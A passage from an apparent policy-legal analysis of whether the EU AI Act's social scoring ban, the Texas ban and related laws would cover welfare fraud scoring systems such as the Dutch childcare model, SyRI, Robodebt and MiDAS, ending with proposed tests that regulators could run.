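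Related data can still be weak evidence. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 single parents on Leila's allowance hide a partner, and 30 of those 50 use more than 90 cubic metres of water a year. Of the 950 who hide nobody, 95 also use that much, because of a leak, a garden or a lot of washing. An agency that flagged everyone above 90 cubic metres would flag 125 people, 95 of them wrongly. The Belgian requirement of corroboration is therefore sensible.

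Data about household rubbish can be related or unrelated to a benefit, depending on what it records. Belga News Agency's *Flanders could check household waste to determine social housing fraud* reports a plan to check how much rubbish social housing tenants put out. A tenant who has moved out produces none, so the amount depends on whether the tenant is meeting the duty to live there. In one of the European Commission's examples of prohibited scoring, a municipality marks residents down for leaving rubbish out on the wrong day, which has no bearing on their entitlement to anything.

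Whether foreign travel data is related to a benefit also depends on which details are used. If a benefit stops after four weeks abroad, the length of a trip is part of the legal condition, but the destination is not. A model that gave more points for trips to Morocco than for trips to Spain would be using travel as a proxy for ethnic origin. Leila might expect that she must declare a long absence, but not that the agency would get her bookings from an airline.

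A claimant's postcode may affect how much rent the allowance covers, but it neither causes errors in her claim nor results from them. If the model counts the postcode against her, that is because of how other people's claims in the area turned out.

Debts can be relevant if a benefit has an asset limit. Otherwise, the causal argument for using them is that people in debt have a stronger motive to hide income. That argument concerns temptation rather than a legal condition, and it would apply to a large share of people on benefits. Lighthouse Reports pointed out that several characteristics that raised people's scores in Rotterdam, including financial problems, are among the reasons people need welfare. Rent arrears are harder to classify. They could mean that Leila no longer lives in the flat, but she is at least as likely to be short of money.

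Data that are related to a benefit on every criterion can still lead to discrimination. The Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism warned in its final report that filtering people by postcode, education or income can inadvertently introduce a prohibited distinction, according to Advalvas' *'Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude'* (2026). Income is related to Leila's allowance because it is the main condition, but an agency that inspects mainly the poorest claimants may still inspect far more migrants than other people.

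### How one panel judged 17 variables

In June 2023 the nonprofit Algorithm Audit brought together five people to judge which variables a city could use to select welfare recipients for a re-check. They included two academics, an alderman and staff of two ombudsman offices. The panel published its advice as El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*. It considered 17 variables from Rotterdam's model and accepted six:

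- age;
- missed appointments with the city;
- reminders to send in information;
- taking part in a programme to find work;
- type of household, such as living with a partner or a housemate;
- the rule that adjusts welfare for people who share living costs.

It rejected the other 11, including postcode, gender, number of children, low literacy, ADHD, visits to a psychologist, and caseworkers' ratings of assertiveness and professional appearance.

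El Aazani and colleagues concluded that a city has to weigh relevance against the risk of discrimination for each variable separately. The panel first considered using only characteristics that people can choose, but found that this would not work. People can't choose their age, yet cities have good reason to exempt those over pension age from re-checks. People can in principle choose where they live, but often can't in practice. Relevance alone was not enough either, because low literacy makes mistakes on forms more likely but is also a proxy for origin.

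Using household type is easy to defend because the amount of welfare depends on it. The case for using age is weaker. Cities exempt pensioners, but that doesn't justify treating a 25-year-old as riskier than a 50-year-old, and the advice gives little other support for scoring by age.

The panel would be more lenient if a city used re-checks to help people correct their claims rather than to catch their mistakes. A city could then use low literacy to find people who need help with forms. This fits the ban, under which both the data and the treatment matter. Favouring some people can amount to treating others worse (section 2), but a letter offering help with a form takes nothing from anyone else.

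### Many odd variables do predict

Critics of the ban object that relatedness is a matter of degree. With enough data, analysts can find a link between almost any two facts, and some of the links are real. Lenders have used unconventional data to assess people with no credit history, including small farmers in China who had few assets or bank records. If a variable predicts which claims are wrong, it is hard to call it unrelated to them.

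Leaving out useful variables also means checking more honest claimants. On section 6's figures for Rotterdam, random checks found a breach in about 21 of 100 cases, and the model in perhaps 32. To find 21 breaches, the city would have had to check 100 people at random but only about 66 chosen by the model, so random checks would have burdened about 34 more people who had done nothing wrong.

Lawmakers have rejected some data without asking whether they predict anything. The European Commission notes that the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit requires lenders to assess borrowers from their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and bars them from obtaining information from social networks for this purpose. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) similarly distinguishes credit scoring, which analyses financial flows, from prohibited social scoring, which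 draws on data from many contexts that do not, on their face, concern the decision.

One reason for such limits is that people need to be able to contest the evidence against them. Suppose 24 in 100 claimants with prepaid phones have wrong claims, and the same is true of claimants with high water use. Correlation gives no reason to prefer one variable to the other. But Leila can explain high water use by showing the inspector a plumber's bill for a leak, whereas if she has a prepaid phone, she can only insist that she isn't like other people who have one.

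Using data can also damage the setting they came from. If a record of addiction treatment lowers someone's chance of getting help to find work, some people will avoid treatment. A correlation may also come from an agency's past choices about whom to investigate, as section 6 explained. The variable then predicts the agency's behaviour as much as the claimants'.

Prediction still matters despite these arguments, because data that predict nothing cannot justify choosing one person over another for a check. But a correlation alone should not be enough. The European Commission's phrase "no apparent connection" can support this view, since a connection that only the model can detect is hardly apparent.

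A causal connection to a legal condition seems the best of the four criteria because it ties the data to the claim, not to the kind of person who makes it. But an agency can invent a causal story for almost anything. It could say, for example, that poor performance at work suggests a second, undeclared job. A regulator would need evidence that the link is real, and should reject arguments about a claimant's general honesty.

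An advantage of a statutory list is that people can read it. Since 2021, China has published annually updated catalogues of the data that authorities may use in public credit assessments and the rewards and penalties they may impose. But a list protects people only if it is selective, and the SyRI law's list excluded almost nothing.

### Heavy consequences for small lapses

The ban's other alternative concerns what happens to people after they receive a score. In one of the European Commission's examples, a public agency profiles families to find children at risk. It combines data on the parents' mental health and unemployment with information about their behaviour from several contexts. Inspectors visit families with high scores, and the authorities remove children from their parents, in some cases over minor lapses such as a few missed doctor's appointments or traffic fines.

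In the municipality example from section 2, lapses such as late library books or too little volunteering can put residents on a blacklist. Blacklisted residents lose their benefits and face closer surveillance.

The European Commission compares how severely the treatment affects a person's rights with how serious the behaviour was, taking into account the authority's aim. It also considers fairness and social justice. Treatment can be unjustified without being excessive, for example if it has no legitimate aim.

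Both examples are easy. Protecting children is a legitimate aim, but no agency could defend taking a child from its parents over a traffic fine. The Commission accepts a more informative example, in which an insurer raises a driver's premium because a device in the car shows that he speeds, provided the increase is proportionate to the risk. The higher premium reflects the danger created by the driver's own conduct.

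### What if the person did nothing wrong?

Most people whom a fraud score selects have not behaved in this way. Leila and Owen both declared their income correctly, so it is not obvious what behaviour an inspection or a debt could be proportionate to in their cases.

The view that innocent behaviour can never justify worse treatment is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's rules for high-risk benefits systems. Every false flag would then count as disproportionate treatment. Since every scoring system makes some mistakes, this would in effect prohibit them all.

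If an agency could treat the fraud its model predicts as the relevant behaviour, it could justify treating an innocent person harshly by predicting a serious offence. The recital on the neighbouring ban on crime prediction also counts against this reading because, according to the European Commission, it explains that people should be judged on what they actually do rather than on what software predicts from their traits.

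A better solution is to ask what the treatment is for. A check gathers information, so the agency should compare the burden of the check with what it is likely to find. The person checked need not have done anything wrong, as with random checks. A demand for repayment corrects a past payment, so the right amount is the overpayment. Owen had received no overpayment, so a debt of $5,525 was unjustified, however reasonable the agency's suspicion. A penalty responds to conduct, so it needs proof of that conduct.

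This reading fits the Act's wording if treatment can be "unjustified" without any behaviour to compare it with. The European Commission appears to think it can, and also refers to the general EU law principle of proportionality, under which a measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary and not excessive. But its guidelines never discuss someone who has done nothing wrong, and no court has yet ruled on the point.

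Honest mistakes fall between these cases. The invented Dutch parent in section 4 paid €80 too little towards childcare, which would justify reducing her benefit by about €77. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay 150 times as much. El Aazani and colleagues note that French administrative law gives people a right to make a mistake in good faith. Their panel would treat errors in a claim first as a failure of the system, which the city and the claimant should correct together.

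### From a letter to the loss of all income

The guidelines do not rank the consequences of a score. Ordering them by their effect on someone whose claim is correct gives a rough scale:

| Consequence | Effect on someone with a correct claim | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for recent payslips | Some time and worry | A random draw, or a score that uses related data |
| Request for documents several years old | Effort, and sometimes an impossible task | A specific discrepancy in the person's records |
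| Home visit | Loss of privacy, and suspicion among neighbours | Specific facts that a letter could not settle |
| Payments stopped during a check | Unpaid rent or bills | Strong evidence that the person is not entitled |
| Demand for repayment | A false debt | Proof of an overpayment, up to its amount |
| Fraud penalty or blacklisting | A larger debt, and stigma in other dealings | Proof of intent |
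| Loss of all income | Possible loss of home | Proof that the person does not qualify |

The order is not fixed. For someone who has fled a violent partner, an unannounced visit may be worse than a month's delay in payment. Small burdens also add up, so a letter every few months for years can amount to harassment. The harm also depends on how much money people have left. After paying her rent, Leila has €1,120 a month with the allowance and €800 without it. A welfare recipient with no other income who lost the benefit would have nothing.

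Whether a score can justify a consequence therefore depends on the consequence. If the score is accurate and the agency writes to 100 people who score 0.31, it bothers 69 people who have done nothing wrong, which may be acceptable if the letters are polite and easy to answer. If it stops a €320 monthly allowance for the same 100 people, each month it withholds €22,080 from people who are fully entitled to it and prevents at most €9,920 in payments that were not due.

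The scale of the data collection also matters. Belgium's household fraud checks, which use water and energy consumption data, have brought in only a few million euros of a predicted €100 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium's fight against household fraud sees lackluster results*. A measure that looked proportionate when parliament passed it can look much less proportionate once its results are known.

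### Is scoring unavoidable?

The most general argument against a ban is that societies often have to divide things in short supply, such as social housing or places in a training programme. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some hospitals had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. When price should not decide and equal shares are impossible, someone has to rank people. Any ranking leaves some of them worse off, so "unfavourable treatment" can't distinguish a bad score from a good one. Abolishing the score would leave the ranking to officials, who may be less consistent and harder to check.

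On this view, the law should deal with the risk that software adds to a ranking that would happen anyway. It could limit what data goes into a score and how the score is used, require tests of the score's quality, and give people a way to challenge it, with stricter duties where more is at stake. A ban would then be needed only for the most extreme cases. The evidence in earlier sections gives this argument some support. In Amsterdam, caseworkers had their own biases, and Dutch officials investigated everyone of Ghanaian nationality without using a model.

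However, the argument fits benefits less well than housing queues. The law entitles Leila to €320 whatever anyone else receives, so the agency doesn't have to ration benefits. Inspectors' time is scarce, but nobody wants to be inspected, so a fraud score distributes a burden. Random selection is therefore a serious alternative. Unlike a ventilator given to a patient who doesn't need one, a visit to an honest claimant isn't wasted, because it confirms that the payment is correct and helps show how common errors are.

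In its May 2026 interim report, *Principes voor profilering*, the Dutch State Commission proposed that the government stop its current data-driven profiling and use random samples instead, or check everyone where that is possible. If the government still considers profiling necessary, the commission wants it to prove first that the profiling works and does not discriminate. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee behind the report, explained the proposal in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) and said that research shows random sampling to be at least as effective.

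That claim is too strong if it refers to errors found per check. Rotterdam's model and DUO's selection process both had higher hit rates than random checks (section 6), although it is unclear how much DUO's score contributed. Random checks do, however, spread the burden evenly by giving every claimant the same small chance of a visit. The commission's demand that agencies prove a benefit before they profile anyone is easier to defend than the claim that profiling has none.

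Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) recommends that states prohibit risk profiling altogether in social security, law enforcement and migration, and accepts safeguards in other areas. There is good reason to be stricter in these areas than with an online shop, because a customer who dislikes the shop's scoring can buy elsewhere, while Leila can't take her claim to another agency. But a prohibition would also cover a score that led only to a polite letter or an offer of help, which El Aazani and colleagues would allow.

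A ban and a graded rule can be combined, as in the AI Act, which bans some scores and regulates others as high-risk. The ban's last condition is its weak point, because it is vague and leaves each agency to judge its own data and its own treatment of people case by case. The consumer credit directive is firmer. It forbids lenders to look at a borrower's social network, so they don't have to judge how closely it is related to a loan. Lawmakers could exclude some data from benefit scores in the same way, starting with nationality and behaviour on social platforms, and keep case-by-case judgement for data such as water use.

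## Would the bans have stopped these systems?

The social scoring ban took effect in February 2025, after the Dutch, Australian and Michigan agencies had abandoned the harmful practices, and the AI Act has never applied in Australia or Michigan. Whether the ban would have stopped them is therefore hypothetical, but the question is useful because these systems have a well-documented history and the ban has hardly any. The first obstacle is that Article 5(1)(c) covers only AI systems, a limit that applies before any question about data or proportionality arises.

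### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system by seven elements. The system runs on machines, operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, has explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs, produces outputs such as predictions or decisions, and can influence its surroundings through them. Most of these elements exclude little software. Payroll software, for example, runs on a machine and has an objective. Adaptation is optional, and software that works out a result alone has enough autonomy even if a person types in the data.

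The element that matters is inference, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). These guidelines are not binding. They accept two families of techniques as inference:

- **Machine learning**, in which software finds patterns in data. One of the Commission's examples is a fraud detection system trained on labelled transactions. Leila's risk score is the same kind of system.
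- **Logic- and knowledge-based approaches**, in which experts write down what they know as rules and facts, and software reasons from these to a conclusion. The Commission's example is early software for medical diagnosis.

The guidelines exclude "basic data processing", meaning software that follows fixed rules written by people and involves no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. They also exclude some systems that speed up or approximate established mathematical methods, traditional problem-solving rules such as those in older chess programs, and simple predictions such as assuming that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average.

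### The same score, with and without AI

Suppose Leila's agency scrapped its model and an official wrote a points table instead. Irregular hours add 15 points, a recent change of address adds 16, and the agency checks everyone above 25. Leila would get 31 points and the same letter asking for her payslips. But the table is probably basic data processing, so it could not be a prohibited social score or a high-risk system.

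The source of the points also matters. If the official had copied them from a model trained on past cases, the agency would have used learning to build the system, and the table would arguably count as AI. An auditor could not tell from the table alone whether the points came from such a model.

The line between fixed rules and encoded expertise is also unclear. An official who gives points for irregular hours is turning experience into rules, much as doctors did for the early diagnostic programs. In its guidelines, the European Commission calls those programs a prominent example of AI, but it also refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems".

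The exclusion for mathematical methods mentions linear and logistic regression, standard statistical techniques that an agency could easily use for a fraud score. The wording may exclude only software that speeds up these techniques, or it may exclude the techniques themselves. The Commission treats many years of use as one sign that a system belongs in this group. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the rights group Irish Council for Civil Liberties, calls this reasoning "bizarre" and argues that length of use should be irrelevant. It also objects to the guidelines excluding some machine learning because of its modest performance.

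The objection is fair, because an old or crude score can also send inspectors to the wrong people. A regulator could still treat a regression-based fraud score as AI, since the Commission counts fraud detection trained on labelled data as AI and warns against applying the definition mechanically.

The 2026 texts do not change this threshold. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems refer to the 2025 definition and state that not every automated decision-making system falls under the Act. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July amendment, lists a new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, but no change to the scoring ban or the definition of AI.

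### The five conditions applied

The table applies the ban's conditions in order, as if each system had been running in the EU after February 2025.

| Condition | Childcare benefit model | SyRI | Student grant profile | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI system | Yes: self-learning | Unknown: secret model | Probably not: fixed points | No: arithmetic | Probably not: fixed logic trees |
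| 2. Evaluates or classifies people over time | Probably | Yes | Doubtful: facts from one moment | Doubtful: a debt, not a rating | Yes: fraud findings |
| 3. Uses behaviour or personal characteristics | Yes: citizenship | Yes: 17 categories of data | Yes: age, education, distance | Yes: income | Yes: wages and answers |
| 4. Score leads to worse treatment | Yes: stopped payments | Yes: risk reports | Yes: home visits | Yes: debts | Yes: penalties |
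| 5. Unrelated context, or unjustified treatment | Yes | Probably: pooled data | Probably: education | Yes: false debts | Yes: false accusations |
| Would the ban apply? | Yes | If the model was AI | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Confidence | Fairly high | Low | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Decisive condition | Fifth | First | First | First | First |

### The childcare model and the Commission's example

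The European Commission gives an example of prohibited scoring that closely follows the Dutch childcare affair, which it cites in a footnote. In the example, a tax authority profiles recipients of child benefit on "criteria such as low income, dual nationality, social behaviour" and sorts suspects into categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence". It then inspects their files, stops many of their payments, demands money back and refuses the usual repayment arrangements. The Commission considers this prohibited on both grounds in the last condition, because the data are unrelated and the treatment is unjustified.

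The example simplifies what happened. In the Netherlands, officials, not the model, applied the label of intent or gross negligence, mostly by default. The model also used Dutch citizenship, not dual nationality. Neither difference would have taken the system outside the ban. A flag alone stopped a family's payments, so the score led directly to serious and unjustified treatment.

Two doubts remain about whether the ban would have applied. The model scored each new application, and under the stricter Danish reading of the time condition (section 2), a single score on the day of application might not count as an evaluation over a period. It is also unclear which statistical method the developers used, so the authority might have argued that the model was too simple to count as AI. That argument would be weak for a model that adjusted its own scoring as new cases came in.

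Even if the ban had applied from the model's first day in 2013, it would have prevented only part of the harm. It would not have stopped the group investigations, the blacklist or the all-or-nothing repayment rule, because these came from officials and legislation, which the ban covers only when an AI score plays a sufficiently important role.

### SyRI and the secret model

The Dutch government described SyRI as data matching with a simple decision tree. SyRI was AI if software derived the tree from past cases, but probably not if officials wrote it by hand. The Hague court could not find out which was the case because the state kept the model secret.

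A market surveillance authority would be in a stronger position than the court was, because the European Commission expects the operator of a scoring system to explain how it works and which data it uses. But the state would first reply that SyRI was not an AI system, so the authority had no power over it. The Commission's guidelines do not make clear who must prove whether a system is an AI system.

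If SyRI counted as AI, the state would have had more difficulty arguing that it did not meet the ban's other conditions. Analysts could drop people the model had selected but could not add others, so the score played an important role in every risk report. Nobody investigated the reports from the Capelle project, but the ban also covers a system that could lead to worse treatment, even if it has not done so.

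Under the European Commission's guidelines, the last condition covers data with no apparent connection to the purpose of the score, and data used in a way that leads to "generalised surveillance". The second description fits SyRI better than the other four systems, because the agencies used SyRI on whole neighbourhoods.

The state would have pointed out that a statute listed the data SyRI could use, and the Commission treats such a list as a sign of lawful evaluation. But the court found that the statute breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The Commission mentions that ruling in the same footnote as the childcare affair, but does not say whether the ban would have covered SyRI.

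### The student grant profile was rule-based

In another of the European Commission's examples, an authority looks for fraud in student housing grants. Its system uses internet connections, family status or level of education as signs of risk, which the Commission says "do not seem relevant, nor justified". DUO's profile was similar, using age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. Of these, only distance is obviously linked to the grant, which depends on living away from one's parents.

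The example assumes that the authority uses an AI system, and DUO probably did not. DUO's staff set fixed points based on experience, so the profile resembles the official's points table in Leila's case. It is also doubtful that the profile met the time condition. DUO could read a student's age, course and address from its registers on a single day, and the Commission excludes one-time ratings based on data from a very specific context. DUO's best defence against the ban would therefore have been that its method was too simple to be covered.

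Amnesty International Nederland and its partners raised this problem early, in a memo to the Dutch regulator. They noted that the DUO profile was rule-based and that it was unclear whether the Act covered such profiles. They asked the regulator to interpret "AI system" broadly, so that definitions would not obstruct action against discrimination. The Commission's guidelines have since made that reading harder to defend, although they do not bind a court.

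The memo's other warning has held up better. Amnesty International Nederland and its partners feared that attention to the AI Act would lead regulators to neglect algorithms that discriminate but fall outside its definitions. They stressed that a discriminatory system is illegal whether or not it is AI. DUO's case supports them. The data protection regulator found the profile discriminatory and unlawful without needing the AI Act, though only after DUO had used it for more than a decade.

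### Robodebt and MiDAS calculated without AI

Robodebt is the easiest of the five cases. Dividing Owen's $26,000 by 26 fortnights is simple arithmetic, and the European Commission does not count software that only computes averages or follows fixed instructions as AI. Even if a court disagreed, Robodebt's output was an amount of money owed, not a rating of the person who owed it.

MiDAS is a little harder. Its fraud findings were judgements about people, and it reached them by passing claimants' answers through a chain of rules, often with no official involved. It is closer to the software that Recital 12 of the Act excludes, which runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", though a lawyer could compare it with an expert system that reasons from symptoms to a diagnosis. If a court treated MiDAS as AI, the ban would very probably apply, given the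 false accusations and heavy penalties.

The high-risk duties would not have covered Robodebt either, because they too apply only to AI systems. The same would be true if the high-risk list included AI for debt collection, which some respondents to a 2025 consultation suggested adding and the Commission agreed only to monitor.

Existing law still applied to both systems. Robodebt was unlawful under Australia's social security law. In Michigan, the courts used the state constitution's guarantee of due process, which applies to a computer program just as it does to a clerk.

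In the EU, data protection law would probably have been the first legal obstacle to these systems. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, a system that falls outside the AI Act's bans may still be unlawful under the GDPR. The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions (section 3) would cover a debt or a fraud finding that software issued alone, whether or not the software was AI. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and it would be inaccurate to record that Owen earned $1,000 in a fortnight when he earned nothing.

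These protections have limits. A member state can authorise fully automated decisions by law, so a legislature could try to permit automated income averaging. Rules also have to be enforced, and Robodebt ran for years after government lawyers first warned about it. Another ban would have helped only if somebody outside the department could have enforced it sooner.

### Bans outside the EU

In November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The recommendation is not binding, and because it does not define social scoring, it can't settle whether a fraud score counts as social scoring.

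The Texas *Business and Commerce Code* has prohibited some government social scoring since 1 January 2026, in terms that partly match the EU ban's.

| | EU ban | Texas ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Public and private bodies | State and local government, except hospital districts and public higher education |
| Period of time | The evaluation must cover "a certain period of time" | No such condition |
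| Intent | Not required | Intent to calculate or assign "a social score or similar categorical estimation" |
| Worse treatment in an unrelated context | Covered | Covered |
| Unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Covered | Covered |
| Violation of other legal rights | Not a separate ground | A separate ground |
| Enforcement | National authorities | Attorney general only |

The Texas Legislature's original bill opened with nearly the same words as the EU ban, including the reference to a period of time. The final law omits that reference, so a Texas agency could not defend a score by showing that it rated each person only once.

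The intent requirement may be a smaller loophole than it looks. The agency must intend to calculate a score, but the law does not say that it must intend to treat anyone badly. An agency that commissions a fraud model plainly intends to calculate something. It would argue that the number estimates whether a claim is correct and is not a valuation of the person. European agencies could have argued much the same under the 2021 draft of the AI Act (section 2). The Texas courts would have to decide whether a fraud score is a "similar categorical estimation".

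The Texas rule would probably give similar results for the five systems, because it too covers only AI systems, which Texas law defines by their capacity to infer. The childcare model would be the most likely to fall under it. The rule's separate ground for violations of legal rights is broader than anything in the EU ban. That ground would fit MiDAS well, since Michigan's courts treated it as a matter of due process, but the rule would apply only if MiDAS counted as AI.

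Enforcement of the Texas law is much weaker than in the EU. Individuals cannot sue under it, but they can complain to the attorney general, who must give the agency written notice and 60 days to fix the problem. If the agency does so and documents the change, the attorney general cannot sue. An agency could therefore score people unlawfully for two years, switch the system off within the 60 days and pay no penalty. The civil penalty for a violation that cannot be fixed is between $80,000 and $200,000.

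### What would apply in Michigan and Australia today?

The Texas law does not apply in Michigan, and the EU Act does not govern how Michigan or Australia treats its own benefit claimants. Neither place appears to have a general ban on social scoring, but both have rules that more directly address what went wrong.

After the MiDAS affair, Michigan amended its unemployment law so that the agency may not find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy in someone's reported income. An employee must examine the facts and decide independently whether the person acted intentionally. The rule applies to any computer, so it doesn't depend on the definition of AI. It would have stopped the findings that MiDAS made alone, but it would have done less for claimants whose cases also went to staff, since many of those findings were wrong too. Claimants can also rely on the Michigan Supreme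 Court's 2022 ruling that the state can owe damages for violating its constitution.

In Australia, the Federal Court's 2019 declaration in the Amato case is still a legal obstacle to debts based only on averaged income, and the High Court's 2026 ruling (section 7) covers income whose exact dates are unknown. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act requires agencies and companies to say in their privacy policies if they use a computer program to make decisions that significantly affect people, or to do much of the work behind those decisions. The new duty does not prohibit anything and, like Michigan's rule, covers computer programs in general. Owen would have learned from the privacy policy that software was involved, but not that it was averaging his income.

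### Enforcement of the EU ban

The AI Act requires the European Commission to review the Act's list of bans every year. The first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (20 May 2026), describes a ban that nobody had yet been able to enforce. The rules on enforcement would apply only from 2 August 2026, and member states were still designating the authorities responsible. Section 2 gave August 2025 as the start of supervision and enforcement, but that was the date for the rules on penalties and on setting up the authorities.

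Most member states saw no need to change the bans, and several told the Commission that they lacked practical experience with them. The review reports no investigation or ruling on social scoring. digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report* (2026), a summary on the Portuguese government's website, attributes this to an "absence of reported breaches". The Commission's text is more cautious. The lack of cases is weak evidence of how many agencies comply, because authorities could not yet act on a breach.

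The European Commission also searched an OECD database for harmful uses of AI that the media had reported between January 2024 and May 2025. It examined about 30% of the 3,791 incidents more closely. Roughly two-thirds of these, or about 750, either fell under an existing ban or were serious enough to be considered for one. The Commission names real-time biometric identification and emotion recognition at work as examples of incidents that an existing ban appeared to cover, but it does not name social scoring.

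Among the incidents in essential services that it reviewed, the Commission often found reports of an algorithm that flagged housing benefit recipients for fraud, leading to needless investigations and violations of their rights. It classed these incidents as high-risk rather than prohibited. The description closely matches the British Housing Benefit system, which wrongly flagged about 200,000 people. If this classification is a guide, a large number of false flags is not enough to make a score prohibited.

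By early December 2026, national authorities had been able to enforce the bans for about four months, so any decision on a welfare score by then would have been quick. Existing decisions on such scores relied on other laws. Dutch regulators and courts applied data protection, discrimination and human rights law, and the French case over the family benefits score also concerns discrimination. The Commission's next review of the bans is due in 2026 and should be the first to draw on some experience of enforcing them.

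## How could the line be written as tests that a regulator can run?

EU regulators can now enforce the social scoring ban, but Article 5(1)(c) uses terms such as "unrelated" and "disproportionate" without providing a way to measure them. The European Commission expects whoever runs a scoring system to justify it (section 2), but does not say how much evidence is enough.

Two Dutch texts come closest to filling the gap. NTA 8047 is an agreement on how to test profiling algorithms for indirect discrimination. The Dutch standards body NEN published it in mid-2026, and public bodies can choose whether to use it, according to Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026). *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, a draft bill by the Dutch MPs Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, would make similar tests compulsory. Algorithm Audit, the nonprofit that examined the student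 grant score, helped write it.

Both texts cover only algorithms that fall outside the AI Act. Most of the Dutch government's algorithms do. Of 273 algorithms with a large impact on people at 14 ministries, only 13 counted as high-risk AI. A regulator could run the same tests on an AI model, because they examine a system's inputs and results, regardless of the technique it uses.

The six tests below are a proposal. Some parts come from the Dutch texts or from checks that agencies already run.

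| Test | Input | Procedure | Pass condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the variables | Every variable, with its source | Link each one to a legal condition of the benefit | Evidence supports every link | Similar check in the Dutch bill, not in force |
| Rerun the model | Code, training data, past cases | Retrain without each disputed variable | Each variable kept adds hits that a fairer model would miss | Some agencies do it voluntarily |
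| Compare groups | Flags and outcomes by group | Calculate flag rates and false-flag rates | Gaps are small, or the agency can justify them | Flag rates: in the voluntary agreement |
| Compare with random checks | Results of a random sample | Compare the two hit rates | The model does clearly better | Some agencies do it; compulsory under the bill |
| Check what follows a flag | Time-stamped case records | Look for consequences before a person has checked the facts | There are none beyond a request for information | GDPR limits apply; the record check is a proposal |
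| Count successful challenges | Decisions, objections, appeals | Count reversals and recheck uncontested cases | Few decisions turn out wrong | Proposal |

The first two tests address whether the data are unrelated to the benefit. The random comparison and the last two tests address whether the treatment is justified and proportionate. Comparing groups is mainly useful for applying discrimination law, which applies whether or not a score meets the ban's conditions.

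### An invented agency

An agency pays a benefit to 100,000 people, and 3,000 of their claims contain an irregularity. Its model flags 5,000 people. Group A could be people with a migration background, and group B everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Claims with an irregularity | 600 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Flags | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
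| Irregularities found (hits) | 250 | 500 | 750 |
| Hit rate | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| False flags | 2,250 | 2,000 | 4,250 |
| False flags as a share of correct claimants | 11.6% | 2.6% | 4.4% |

The disputed variable in the model is whether someone works irregular hours. Half of group A (10,000 people) and an eighth of group B (also 10,000) work irregular hours. Everyone the model flags works irregular hours.

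### Tracing a variable to the law

For each variable, the agency would name the register it comes from, the law that allowed the transfer and the benefit condition it helps to check. Irregular hours, for example, come from payroll records and relate to the income condition, but the link is weak by the causal standard in section 8. Hiding income would leave a trace in income records but would not make anyone's hours irregular. At most, irregular hours make an honest mistake more likely. The regulator could reasonably mark the variable as disputed and apply the next test to it.

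The Dutch bill would require more than relevance. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann list six grounds for rejecting a variable:

- The law forbids its use.
- It is a proxy for a protected trait and the agency cannot justify it.
- Nobody can give a reason why it should predict a violation.
- It rests on an official's opinion, such as a rating of how well groomed someone is.
- It reflects a passing situation, such as the many restaurant workers who claimed unemployment benefit during the pandemic.
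- The data are unreliable, for example because a recorded "violation" may be a mistake that someone later corrected.

The agency would have to explain why none of these applies to any variable it keeps. That takes judgement, because the MPs' examples of proxies for ethnic origin include language skills, neighbourhood, a recently issued citizen number and income, which an agency must know to pay a means-tested benefit.

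The requirement to give a reason would have caught a problem in Amsterdam's Smart Check. According to the MPs, living at the same address for three years raised a person's score. Staff could see that this variable had raised the score, but nobody could explain why it should.

An agency could evade the tracing test by merging variables. A "household stability index" might come entirely from lawful registers and still contain the number of times someone has moved. The regulator should therefore trace the original records rather than the merged variable.

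### Rerunning the model without it

*Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, reports that some of the Dutch data professionals interviewed already compare a model's performance with and without a variable. The agency has to retrain the model each time, because the remaining variables may supply much of the information that the removed one provided.

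Suppose the retrained model also flags 5,000 people but finds 720 irregularities, 30 fewer than before, so the hit rate falls from 15% to 14.4%. It now flags 1,500 people in group A, with 200 hits, and 3,500 in group B, with 520. False flags drop from 2,250 to 1,300 in group A and rise from 2,000 to 2,980 in group B. The share of correct claimants flagged becomes 6.7% in A and 3.8% in B.

A regulator would probably conclude that the agency should drop the variable. To justify indirect discrimination, an organisation must show that it had no reasonable, less discriminatory alternative. Weerts explains that an alternative still counts as reasonable if it is slightly less effective or costs marginally more. Losing 4% of the hits seems slight, but the total number of false flags has risen by 30 and the burden has moved towards group B.

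The agency cannot get the figure of 720 from its old files, because it never investigated the people whom only the new version flags. If both versions flag the same 3,500 people, the agency has to investigate another 1,500 to get that figure. In this example, there would be 150 irregularities among the 1,500 people whom only the old version flags, and 120 among the 1,500 whom only the new version flags. By the usual 95% standard, a difference of that size could be chance, so the agency could not even be sure that irregular hours helped.

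Dropping a variable does not always work. If the outcome that the model predicts is linked to a protected trait, the retrained model will reproduce the link through other variables. Weerts says the only algorithmic alternative may then be a new model that predicts something else. For example, a well-known American health care model used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness and underestimated the needs of Black patients. When researchers predicted the presence of chronic conditions instead, the scores became less skewed.

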